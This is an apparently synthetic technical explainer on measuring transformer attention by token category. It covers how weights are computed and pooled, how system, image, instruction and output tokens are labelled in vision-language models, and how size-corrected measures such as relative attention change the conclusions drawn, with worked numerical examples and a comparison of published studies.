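# Splitting Transformer Attention by Token Category

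## Attention weights and the ways they are averaged

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are small pieces of text or other material. It keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and updates it step by step. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most language models and many models that take images as input now use it. The transformer's central operation is attention, which updates a token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens. Each of those tokens has an attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 that sets its share of the mix.

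Researchers plot attention weights to find out which parts of an input a model uses. They usually plot averages, because there are too many weights to inspect one by one. They can also reduce the number of values by splitting attention by token category. To do this, they sort the tokens into kinds, such as punctuation, nouns, an opening prompt or an image, and add up the weights that go to each kind.

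### Tokens, layers and heads

A token is often a word, but not always. BERT, a language model built at Google (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018), cuts text into pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000. It also adds a classification token at the start of every sequence and a separator token between passages and at the end. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT's procedure split about 8% of the words in the study's data into several tokens.

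A layer takes in the vectors of all the tokens, updates them and passes them to the next layer. Each layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain that the feed-forward network processes information within one position, while attention moves information between positions. If a noun early in a sentence affects a verb late in it, the effect has to pass through attention in at least one layer.

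Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices, so different heads can draw on different tokens. The original transformer had 8 heads per layer. BERT-base, the smaller BERT model, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in total.

### From queries and keys to a weight

Inside a head, three matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine the attention weights. To compute how much the token being updated (the attending token) draws on another token (the attended token), the head multiplies the attending token's query by the attended token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It then divides the sum by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in the key, 64 in the original transformer. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because they suspected that very large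 sums would make the gradients used in training extremely small.

The result is a score, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns a row of scores into weights by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l}\exp(s_{il})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here *i* is the attending token, *j* the attended token, and *l* runs over all the tokens available to *i*.

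Suppose the input is "The cat sleeps", with one token per word, and the attending token is "sleeps". Let its scores be 0 for "The", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "sleeps". The exponentials of these scores are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which total 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the total gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, which sum to 1.

The weights always sum to 1, so a head must give weight to some tokens. This may be why certain tokens, known as attention sinks, receive a large share whatever their content. Each weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. Adding a fourth token to the example with the same score as "cat" lowers the weight of "cat" from 0.67 to 0.40, although its own score is unchanged.

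### What a weight multiplies

The weight is only one factor in what a head passes on. The other is the value vector. A head's output for the attending token is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The layer joins the outputs of all its heads end to end, multiplies them by one more matrix and adds the result to the token's vector.

If value vectors differ in length, a token with a small weight can contribute more to the output than one with a large weight. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. In the three-token example, if the value vector of "The" has length 10 and the other two have length 1, "The" contributes 0.9, "cat" 0.67 and "sleeps" 0.24, so the token with the smallest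 weight makes the largest contribution.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, ran BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia sequences and measured the length of each value vector after the output matrix had transformed it. In an average head, the lengths typically lay between 0.78 and 1.22 times their mean, but in the most uneven head, the fourth in layer 2, the lengths themselves ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Because a token's contribution depends on this length as well as on its attention weight, the weight is a fair guide to the contribution in some heads and a poor one in others, and the weights alone are not enough to tell which.

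### Which tokens a token can draw on

In BERT, every token can attend to every other token, before or after it. GPT-type models, which generate text from left to right, allow each token to attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Otherwise, a model in training could copy the next token instead of predicting it. A causal mask enforces this restriction by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax. Because *e* to the power of minus infinity is 0, those tokens get an attention weight of 0. Devlin and colleagues describe BERT-base and the first GPT as nearly identical in architecture apart from this mask.

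The table shows one head's weights for "The cat sleeps", computed from the same invented scores without and with the mask. Each row shows the weights for one attending token.

| Attending token | No mask: The | No mask: cat | No mask: sleeps | Mask: The | Mask: cat | Mask: sleeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 |
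| sleeps | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

With the mask, "The" can attend only to itself, so all the weight in its row goes there. Every later token can also attend to "The", but only "sleeps" can attend to "sleeps", so early tokens receive weight from more rows than late ones. The mean weight on "The" over the three rows is 0.25 without the mask and 0.45 with it.

### Pictures as tokens

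The formula doesn't require a token to be text. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut a picture into square patches and fed them to a transformer as if they were words. A picture of *H* by *W* pixels, cut into patches of *P* by *P* pixels, gives *HW/P²* tokens.

Vision-language models combine such patches with text. LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, is a much-studied open example. An image encoder produces one vector per patch. A learned matrix then converts these vectors to the size of the language model's word vectors, and the language model handles them like any other tokens. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) calls them "visual words". A full sequence consists of a system message, the image, the user's instruction and the answer generated so far, usually in that order.

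The order of the image and the question matters because of the causal mask. When the image comes first, the question tokens can attend to the image tokens, but not the reverse. When training LLaVA, Liu and colleagues randomly placed the image before or after the first question in each conversation.

The next version, LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. Patches of 14 by 14 pixels make a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 tokens, while a user's question may have twenty. The image encoder is also a transformer with attention weights. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it has 24 layers and the language model has 32, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). Studies of how much attention a model gives to the image generally use the weights in the language model.

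### Counting the weights

A forward pass (one run of the network over its input) produces one attention weight for each pair of tokens in each head of each layer, for a total of layers × heads × tokens² weights.

For BERT-base and a passage of 128 tokens, the longest that Clark and colleagues used, this comes to 144 heads × 16,384 weights per head, or about 2.4 million. Vision-language models produce far more weights. The table is based on a language model with 32 layers of 32 heads each. *LEMON* (2026), a study of attention across language models, uses the same layout for its examples.

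| Input | Tokens | Weights in one pass |
|---|---|---|
| One LLaVA-1.5 image and 64 text tokens | 640 | 419 million |
| One higher-resolution image, without text | 2,880 | 8.5 billion |
| One video of 64 frames, without text | 10,816 | 120 billion |

*Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) gives 2,880 tokens as the maximum for LLaVA-NeXT, a later version that encodes up to five views of a picture separately. The video figure comes from *Script* (2025), a study of how to discard unnecessary image tokens. A causal mask sets nearly half of the weights to zero, but this helps little. At two bytes per number, the full set for the higher-resolution image would fill 17 gigabytes.

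Each new token of the answer then adds one row of weights in every head, about 656,000 weights in total for the first token after a 640-token prompt.

### Five ways of pooling

Researchers therefore average or sum the weights over heads, layers, attending tokens, decoding steps or inputs. Most published attention maps use several of these averages or sums.

Software often averages attention weights over heads by default. The *MultiheadAttention* module in the PyTorch library returns the mean over heads unless the user turns this off. Older versions had no such option, and in a forum thread, *Getting nn.MultiHeadAttention attention weights for each head*, users advised one another to edit the library's code. Averaging by default fits poorly with the reason for using several heads. Vaswani and colleagues wanted a model to draw on different kinds of information at different positions at once,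 and argued that averaging in a single head inhibits this.

Averaging attention weights over the heads in a layer hides more when those heads differ more, and the evidence on how much they differ is mixed. Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same BERT layer tend to behave similarly. *HydraHead* (2026) found that most layers of Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 28 layers of 16 heads, had at least one pair of heads whose outputs had almost nothing in common, although a comparison of whole layers looked smooth. Because each layer has 120 pairs, finding one such pair is weak evidence that heads differ widely, and the comparison used outputs rather than attention weights. Still, a few unusual heads may be the ones of interest. *Mind What Matters for Reasoning* (2026) found that only a small subset of heads in vision-language models concentrates on the relevant parts of the picture.

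Attention maps can be pooled over layers by a plain mean or by attention rollout, which multiplies the layers' maps together to trace how information travels from the first layer to the last. *Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures* (2026) scales each head's map by a gradient, a measure of how strongly the output responds to each weight, and averages over heads. For models with one uniform kind of attention, it then combines the layers by rollout, with an added term for the part of each vector that bypasses attention. Rollout takes the order of the layers into account, which a mean does not, but both reduce dozens of maps to one. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), an overview of the field, describes attention as mostly local in early layers, concerned with syntax and longer connections in middle layers, and more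 diffuse in late layers, a sequence that cannot be recovered from the single map.

Pooling over attending tokens combines the rows of the attention map. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, did this for GPT-2 small to measure what fraction of each head's attention goes to nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. They summed over every attending token in every sentence but kept all 144 heads separate. These totals don't show whether the attention to nouns came from verbs or from commas. Vig and Belinkov also computed separate shares for each attending part of speech.

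A model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token takes one decoding step. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) defines the sequence at each step as the prompt plus everything generated so far, so the available tokens change from step to step. After a prompt of 640 tokens, an answer of 100 tokens grows from nothing to about 14% of the sequence. A mean over the whole answer therefore combines early steps, when the model has hardly any earlier output to attend to, with later steps, when it has much more.

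Averaging over inputs is the hardest kind of averaging to do without, since a pattern in one sentence may be an accident of that sentence. Clark and colleagues used 1,000 Wikipedia passages, and Vig and Belinkov used 10,000 sentences. The mean represents some heads better than others. One GPT-2 head attends to the previous token in nearly every sentence, so its average looks like its map for any single sentence. A head that responds to content has a different map for each input, and its average may resemble none of them. Heads also can't be matched by position and averaged across models. *LEMON* compared two models with the same 32 × 32 grid and found that the heads whose weights signal hallucination (generated statements without a basis) sit at different places in each.

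For all these averages, the mean of rows that each sum to 1 also sums to 1, so a pooled row looks like a real attention row even if no head produced it.

Summing attention weights by token category shrinks the attention map without averaging over heads or layers. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads each, one token attending to 640 tokens has 655,360 weights. Summing them within four categories (system message, image, instruction, and answer) leaves 4,096 numbers, four for each head in each layer. However, this reduces the weights on all 576 image tokens to one number per head, so a head that concentrates on a single patch looks the same as one that spreads the same total weight over the whole image.

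## Sorting tokens into categories

Summing attention weights by category helps answer a question only if the categories suit that question. A transformer doesn't label its tokens as punctuation or as part of a picture, so researchers assign the labels themselves, and they define the categories differently. Two teams studying the same model can therefore report figures that seem to conflict even when the underlying weights are the same.

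### Kinds of scheme

Most schemes belong to one of six kinds.

| Scheme | Typical categories | Question it suits | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special tokens and punctuation | Separator token, full stops and commas, other tokens | How much attention goes to tokens with little content? | Token identities |
| Parts of speech | Nouns, verbs, determiners | Do some heads follow grammar? | A tagger or an annotated corpus |
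| Parts of a chat template | System prompt, role markers, user's message, answer | Does an answer draw on the question, the standing instructions or its own earlier words? | The template |
| Modality | Text, image, video | Does one kind of input crowd out another? | Markers around each picture |
| Regions of an image | Object, background | Does attention to the image fall on the relevant part? | Boxes or outlines around objects |
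| Role of a generated token in the answer | Introductory words, key word, transition | At which point in the answer does the image matter? | A person or a second model reading the answer |

A scheme based on special tokens and punctuation is the easiest to apply. Clark and colleagues used one for BERT, with categories for the classification token, the separator token, and full stops and commas. They suggested that BERT might treat these tokens differently because its training hides some words but never the two special tokens, and because full stops and commas are the most common tokens apart from "the". A scheme based on frequency alone would put "the" in the same category as the comma.

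Parts of speech usually come from a tagger, a program that labels each word based on its context. The tagger's mistakes carry over into the attention shares. For their tests of grammar, Clark and colleagues instead used the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, a collection of text with grammatical annotations. Annotations follow conventions that a model may not follow. One BERT head picked the possessive ending "'s" where the annotation marks a different word, and Clark and colleagues counted this as correct.

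To sort image tokens by region, the researcher has to match each object's box to the grid of patches. LLaVA-1.5's patches are 14 pixels wide, so a box from pixel 84 to pixel 168 across and from pixel 140 to pixel 224 down covers 6 columns and 6 rows, or 36 of the 576 image tokens. The box must first go through the same padding and resizing as the picture. Few boxes line up with the grid this neatly, so the researcher also needs a rule for patches on the edge, such as counting a patch as object if more than half of it lies inside the box. Sorting by region can matter because attention to the image may not fall on anything useful. *RAVE* (Leng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which attention gathers on corner patches and plain background.

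Labels that describe a generated token's role apply to the attending token. For example, *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026) separates the word that names a fruit from the words leading up to it. The paper calls these labels "POS tags", although they don't mark parts of speech.

Categories from different schemes can overlap. *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* (2026) uses system, image, instruction and output categories for a model that can also generate pictures. The model's output tokens can be image tokens, so "attention to the image" could refer to either the picture supplied or the one being generated. Giving each token two labels, one for its modality and one for its part in the conversation, removes the ambiguity.

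### Labelling the tokens

The labels have to match the exact sequence that enters the language model. That sequence includes everything the chat template adds, such as the fixed text and markers that divide a conversation into turns.

Researchers can find image tokens by searching the input for marker tokens. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) did this in *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment*, which tested whether models can match furniture assembly diagrams to video frames. They searched for the tokens that open and close each picture in Qwen models, and for the token that stands for image content in InternVL, another family of open models. They told video frames and diagrams apart by order, since the questions they analysed always showed the video first. The rule depends on this layout, so it would mislabel the second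 clip as a diagram in another of the study's tasks, which shows two video clips and no diagrams.

Token positions can also shift. Some implementations use a single placeholder for the whole image, then replace it with image vectors. If there are 576 vectors, every later token moves 575 positions along, so labels assigned before the replacement no longer line up with the tokens after the placeholder.

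Linguistic labels apply to words, while attention weights connect tokens. Clark and colleagues convert one to the other by summing the attention *to* the pieces of a split word and averaging the attention *from* them. If word *u* consists of $|u|$ tokens, its weight on word *v* is:

$$W(u \to v) = \frac{1}{|u|}\sum_{i \in u}\sum_{j \in v}\alpha_{ij}$$

Suppose a model without a causal mask splits "sleeps" into "sleep" and "s". The token "cat" gives 0.2 of its attention to "The", 0.3 to itself, 0.4 to "sleep" and 0.1 to "s", so its weight on the word "sleeps" is the sum of the last two, 0.5. "sleep" gives 0.6 to "cat" and "s" gives it 0.2, so the weight from the word "sleeps" to "cat" is their average, 0.4. Each word's weights still sum to 1. If we instead averaged the attention to "sleeps", the weights for "cat" would sum to 0.75, and if we summed the attention from "sleeps", its weights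 would sum to 2.

When measuring attention to a category, each piece of a word can take the word's label, because summing over pieces gives the same total as summing over words. Attention from a category should be averaged over each word's pieces, since otherwise a rare word split into five pieces counts five times as much as a common word kept as one.

Tokens that fit none of the chosen categories, such as newlines and padding, should go into a residual category whose share is reported with the others. Liu and colleagues counted every token outside the pictures and the system prompt as text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the last input token gave 8.1% of its attention to diagrams and 5.0% to video, averaged over six layers. The other share, almost 87%, went to tokens that the search for pictures did not pick out, and a remainder this large needs to be divided further before anyone can interpret it.

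Finally, the shares should sum to 1 for every attending token. A lower total means that some tokens have no label, and a higher one means that some have two. This check has to come before any weights are removed. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), a study of objects that don't belong in their scene, sets all attention to the first token to zero, after which the remaining weights no longer sum to 1. The check doesn't detect wrong labels, so it also helps to read a few sequences printed with their labels.

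### Labels for attending tokens

An attention share also depends on which tokens are attending. Clark and colleagues found that BERT's separator token gave more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other separator. This counts against the idea that the separator gathers information about a whole passage for other tokens to use, because it would then be expected to attend broadly. They could not have tested this idea with an average over all attending tokens.

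In vision-language models, an average over all rows of the attention matrix mostly shows what image tokens attend to. If 576 of a prompt's 640 tokens are image tokens, they account for 90% of the rows. Researchers usually want to know what the answer draws on instead.

Labelling both sides gives a table with a row for each attending category and a column for each attended one. The entry for categories *a* and *b* is the mean share that tokens in *a* give to *b*:

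$$T(a \to b) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i \in a}\sum_{j \in b}\alpha_{ij}$$

Here $|a|$ is the number of tokens in *a*. The example below has one system token, two image tokens, one instruction token and one output token, in that order. Each token spreads its attention equally over itself and the tokens before it.

| Attending category | System | Image | Instruction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
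| Image | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Instruction | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Output | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The six zeros and the 1.00 follow from the causal mask and would be the same in any head, but their positions depend on the template. In the prompts that Gupta and colleagues gave to Qwen2.5-VL, the instruction comes before the image, so image tokens can attend to the instruction but the instruction can't attend to the image.

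### Is the system prompt part of the instruction?

*An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that output tokens in LLaVA-1.5 give 85% of their deep-layer attention to the system prompt. But *LLaVA-Mini* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 80% of deep-layer attention in LLaVA models goes to "instruction" tokens. If the two categories were separate, the shares would add up to far more than 100%.

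Zhang and colleagues wanted to compress an image from 576 tokens to one, and first measured where image tokens matter. They sorted tokens into instruction, vision and response, and averaged attention weights over heads at each layer of four LLaVA models. Their formula for the input uses the same symbol for the tokens before the image as for the user's question, and they state that LLaVA-1.5's system prompt comes before the image. An appendix assigns every token to one of the three categories. By the paper's definitions, the system prompt therefore counts as instruction, along with the user's question. Zhang and colleagues describe their result as consistent with that of Chen and colleagues.

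The wider category does affect the explanation, however. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later layers rely on instructions that have already taken in the visual information. This can be true of the user's question, which follows the image, but not of the system prompt, because the causal mask prevents tokens before the image from attending to it. Their vectors are the same whatever the image shows. If most of the "instruction" attention goes to the system prompt, as the 85% suggests, the explanation covers only a small part of that attention. Chen and colleagues propose that a few "anchor" tokens collect information from the whole input, but anchors in the system prompt can't collect any from the image.

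Merging the two categories also raises the share of attention that instruction tokens give to one another. Suppose there are 40 instruction tokens before the image and 24 question tokens after it. The first 40 can attend only to instruction tokens, so their share is 1 in every layer. If the other 24 give half their attention to instruction tokens and half to the image, the mean share is (40 + 12) / 64, or 81%. A figure over 80% could therefore occur even when the question tokens attend heavily to the image. The response row doesn't have this problem, since every response token comes after the image.

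Zhang and colleagues also use a different denominator: the number of attending tokens that give the attended category any weight. This leaves out system tokens when the attended category is the image. In the five-token example, merging system and instruction gives shares of 0.75 for instruction and 0.25 for the image under the formula for *T*. With their denominator, the image's share becomes 0.50 and the row sums to 1.25. Their instruction row therefore can't be read as shares of 100%, although each entry is a valid average over the tokens it includes.

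### Other doubtful tokens

Some definitions of "system" cover more than the prompt's wording. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) counts everything before the image as system, including the token that starts the sequence. That token is often an attention sink, so a high share of attention to system tokens may not reflect the prompt's wording. A definition by position also fails when the question comes before the image, because the question then counts as system.

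Other models have no system prompt to measure. Leng and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-4B, whose template adds none by default, so its system share was zero. Their four shares still sum to 1, so the weight on the template's opening marker must be counted in another category. The question category seems the most likely, though this is an inference. Comparing these shares with those of a model that has a default system prompt therefore partly compares the two templates.

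Template markers can have separate categories. *Counting Circuits* (2026) notes that the input may contain tags that close the image or open the assistant's turn, as well as the picture and the question. Gupta and colleagues treat each marker and newline as a separate chunk, which gives 13 chunks for LLaVA-OneVision, a later LLaVA model, and 21 for Qwen2.5-VL. In their LLaVA-OneVision example, which has no system prompt, the first marker alone receives about 0.3 of the attention. Counting that marker as part of the instruction would make the user's request appear far more important than it is.

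Some markers also appear to affect the output. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that when text tokens were blocked one at a time, the ones with a substantial effect were consistently role markers and the final token. A broad "text" category would combine these few tokens with many that made little difference.

The table compares how six studies handle the system prompt. One of them, *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025), divides the sequence into image tokens, prompt text tokens and previously generated tokens.

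| Study | Place of the system prompt | Attending tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Own category | Output tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues | Part of instruction | Each category separately |
| Chan and colleagues | System, with everything else before the image | Pooled over positions |
| Leng and colleagues | Own category, zero if the template has none | Answer tokens |
| Gupta and colleagues | Own chunk, separate from markers | The token being generated |
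| *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* | Part of prompt text, by implication | Generated tokens |

### Moving the doubtful tokens

Moving the doubtful tokens to another category and recomputing the shares shows whether a conclusion depends on such choices. Suppose category A has a larger share of attention than category B, and A contains doubtful tokens with a share of *d*. If they move to a category of their own, A stays ahead only if its lead was greater than *d*. If they move to B, the lead must have been greater than 2*d*. For example, suppose the instruction receives 0.45 of the attention, including 0.30 on an opening marker, and the image receives 0.25. The instruction's lead of 0.20 is smaller than the marker's share, so giving the marker its own category puts the image ahead by 0.25 to 0.15.

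LLaVA-Mini counts the system prompt as part of the instruction, which is open to doubt. Moving those tokens to another category wouldn't change the image's share of the response tokens' attention, so that share would still fall sharply in deeper layers. Nor would it change the finding that attention spreads more evenly over the image in early layers than in late ones, because Zhang and colleagues rescaled the weights on image tokens to sum to 1. They also removed all image tokens from four layers at a time and tested LLaVA-1.5 on two sets of questions about pictures. Removal in the early layers destroyed the model's ability to answer from the picture, while removal in the later layers made little difference. This result doesn't depend on how the other tokens are categorized.

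If 85% of the output tokens' attention goes to the system prompt, at most 15% is left for the question, the image and the earlier output together. This contradicts the claim that later layers rely mainly on the user's instruction.

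## Measuring how much attention a category receives

Adding up attention weights by category favours large categories. If a head spread its attention evenly over all tokens, a 576-token image would still receive 24 times as much attention as a 24-token question. Many studies therefore also correct for the number of tokens in each category.

### Three measures

Take one attending token *i* in one head, and let *n* be the number of tokens available to it. If $n_C$ of those tokens belong to category *C*, the three usual measures are:

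$$S_C = \sum_{j \in C}\alpha_{ij}, \qquad A_C = \frac{S_C}{n_C}, \qquad R_C = \frac{S_C}{n_C/n}$$

The attention share $S_C$ shows how the head divides its attention between categories. The attention per token $A_C$ shows how much attention an average token of the category receives. The relative attention $R_C$ shows whether the category receives more attention than its size would explain. $R_C$ is 1 when the category receives as much as it would under uniform attention.

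Suppose a prompt has 40 system tokens, 576 image tokens and 24 instruction tokens, in that order, for a total of 640. The attending token is the last one in the prompt, so it can attend to all 640 tokens. The model uses that token's final vector to predict the first token of the answer. Let the head give 0.60 of its attention to the system tokens, 0.24 to the image tokens and 0.16 to the instruction tokens.

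| Category | Tokens | Share of tokens | Attention share | Attention per token | Relative attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 40 | 0.0625 | 0.60 | 0.01500 | 9.6 |
| Image | 576 | 0.9000 | 0.24 | 0.00042 | 0.27 |
| Instruction | 24 | 0.0375 | 0.16 | 0.00667 | 4.3 |

The image ranks second by attention share and last by the other two measures. An average system token receives 36 times as much attention as an average image token. Both rankings are correct because the image tokens together receive nearly a quarter of the attention, though each receives very little.

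For a single attending token, relative attention is attention per token multiplied by *n*, so both measures rank categories in the same order. But attention per token depends on input length. Uniform attention gives each token 0.0016 in a 640-token prompt and 0.00016 in a 6,400-token prompt, while relative attention is 1 in both.

A category's relative attention is highest when it receives all of the attention. This maximum equals 1 divided by the category's share of the tokens. Here it is 16 for the system prompt, 26.7 for the instruction and only 1.11 for the image, which makes up nine tenths of the input.

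Attention per token is an average, so it may not match what any actual token receives. If the opening token received 0.55 of the system prompt's 0.60, the other 39 system tokens would receive 0.0013 each on average, about three times as much as an average image token rather than 36 times.

### The uniform baseline under a causal mask

With a causal mask, a token at position *i* can attend to *i* tokens, so uniform attention gives each of them a weight of 1/*i*. A category's uniform share is the number of its tokens up to position *i*, divided by *i*. The table shows how this share changes along the example sequence once the model starts to answer.

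| Attending token | Available tokens | System | Image | Instruction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the image | 328 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| Last image token | 616 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Last instruction token | 640 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 100th output token | 740 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 360th output token | 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

If the head's attention to the image stayed at 0.24 throughout the answer, the image's relative attention would still rise from 0.27 at the end of the prompt to 0.42 at the 360th output token, because the growing answer makes the image a smaller share of the available tokens.

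Averaging over every token of the prompt causes a larger distortion, because early tokens receive weight from more rows than late ones. *VidLaDA* (2026), a study of video models, gives the number of rows as *N* − *j* + 1 for the token at position *j* in a sequence of length *N*. In the example, a uniform head would give the system prompt an average share of 0.235, the image 0.764 and the instruction 0.0007. Dividing these averages by each category's share of the prompt would give relative attention of 3.8 for the system prompt and 0.02 for the instruction, even though the head prefers neither.

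Researchers have corrected for this in different ways. *Cognitive Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method for choosing which tokens to keep in memory that multiplies older attention scores by a "forgetting factor", so that early tokens aren't kept just because they have accumulated attention for longer. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, averaged the attention to each token only over the tokens that can attend to it. This corrects for the number of rows in which a token can receive attention, but not for the number of tokens that share the attention in each row. In a sequence of 64 tokens, a uniform head still gives the first token a corrected average of 0.074 and the last token 0.016, because the earliest rows divide their attention among very few tokens.

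Sequence length also affects measures that use a fixed threshold. Gu and colleagues counted a head as having an attention sink on the first token if that token's average attention exceeded 0.3. Because the count tended to fall in longer sequences, they fixed the length at 64 tokens for comparisons. By the same arithmetic, 0.3 is about 4 times the uniform value at 64 tokens and 27 times at 640.

A simpler way to correct category shares is to average the observed and uniform shares over the same attending tokens, then divide the observed average by the uniform average. A head that attends uniformly then scores 1 for every category. Dividing row by row before averaging is less stable, because the first image token has a uniform image share of 1/41 and could score 41 by attending only to itself.

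### A baseline within one category

The baseline also depends on which tokens count as available. Suppose an object covers 36 of the 576 image tokens and receives 0.06 of the attention. Relative to the whole prompt, its score is 1.07, which is almost uniform. Relative to the image, which receives 0.24 in total, its score is 4, because it gets a quarter of the image's attention with a sixteenth of the image's tokens. The head gives much more attention per token to the object than to the rest of the image, but little attention to the image as a whole.

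*Encoded but Unused* (2026), a study of errors in vision-language models, measures attention to an object against a baseline within the same image. It adds up the attention from a word such as "car" to the image tokens inside the car's outline, and does the same for those outside it. It then divides each sum by the total attention to the image and by the number of tokens in that region. The two resulting densities are equal when attention is uniform. In the example, they are 0.0069 inside the outline and 0.0014 outside, a ratio of 5.

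Averaging over heads and attending tokens can mix the two kinds of preference again. *Allocation Before Ranking* (2026), which deals with models that take both audio and video, points out that a raw weight combines how much attention a modality gets with which of its tokens get it. Its method divides each row's weights on audio tokens by their sum, and does the same for video, before averaging over attending tokens and heads. Otherwise, a head that gives 0.80 of its attention to audio would influence the ranking of audio tokens 16 times as much as a head that gives 0.05. The rescaled weights show which audio tokens get more attention than others but no longer show how much attention audio gets in total.

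### Real cases in which the measures disagree

*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen-Image, a text-to-image model. The model wraps each request in a chat template and keeps five template tokens after the request. Li and colleagues measured how image tokens divide their attention between these five tokens and the request tokens, using sets of requests with very different lengths.

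| Requests | Mean tokens in the request | Template's part of attention to text | Template relative to request, per token | Cases in which the template's total is larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "An apple" | 2 | 92% | 4.6 | 98% |
| GenEval | 7.9 | 76% | 6.4 | 89% |
| Qwen-Image-Bench (Chinese) | 60.5 | 36% | 6.2 | 22% |
| DPG-Bench | 82.1 | 29% | 7.2 | 12% |

A case is one head in one layer at one generation step. With short requests, the template receives more attention than the request by every measure. With long requests, the request receives the larger share, but a template token still receives six or seven times as much attention as an average request token.

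Li and colleagues conclude that the template draws attention more strongly as requests get longer. The ratio per token does rise, but most of the attention to text has moved to the request. The ratio may also have risen because long requests contain many minor words, which lower the request's average attention per token. Attention per token supports the claim that template tokens are unusual, but not that they receive most of the attention to text when requests are long.

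Per-token and total attention can rank categories differently in some layers and the same in others. *Look on Demand* (2026) measured attention to text and images in a model that doesn't compress its image tokens. Text received more attention per token in most layers, while the image received more in total only in the early layers. In some of those early layers, text therefore received more attention per token but less in total.

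### The dominance and efficiency indices

The most extensive use of size-corrected measures is Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*. They asked whether models that combine text with other inputs favour text beyond the well-studied case of images. For each generated token, they averaged the attention weights over all heads in two layers, left out attention to earlier output, and rescaled the weights on the input to sum to 1. They then computed two indices from text tokens *T* and other input tokens *O*:

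$$\text{MDI} = \frac{A_T}{A_O}, \qquad \text{AEI} = R_T = \frac{S_T}{n_T/(n_T+n_O)}$$

The Modality Dominance Index (MDI) is the attention per text token divided by the attention per non-text token. The Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) is the relative attention of text, which is its share of the attention divided by its share of the tokens. In the 640-token example, text means the system prompt and instruction together, so 64 tokens receive 0.76 of the attention. The MDI is 28.5 and the AEI is 0.76/0.10, or 7.6.

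The names of these measures are easy to confuse. Chen and colleagues call attention share "allocation" and attention per token "efficiency", summing both over the answer, but Wu and colleagues' efficiency index is a relative measure. *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* also uses "allocation" for the share. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) uses "Relative Attention per Token" to compare attention per image token with attention per text token in the worked examples placed before a question. It counts only attention from the last token.

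Wu and colleagues tested models on exam-style questions with images (MMMU-Pro), questions about videos (MMBench-Video), recordings of emotional speech (IEMOCAP), time series (TS-Reasoning), and networks of connected points, called graphs (GraphGPT-Eval). The early, middle and late values come from the first two, middle two and last two layers.

| Input | Model | MDI, early | MDI, middle | MDI, late | AEI, late |
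|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.26 | 21.12 | 33.10 | 14.24 |
| Image | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3.84 | 54.96 | 26.03 | 13.95 |
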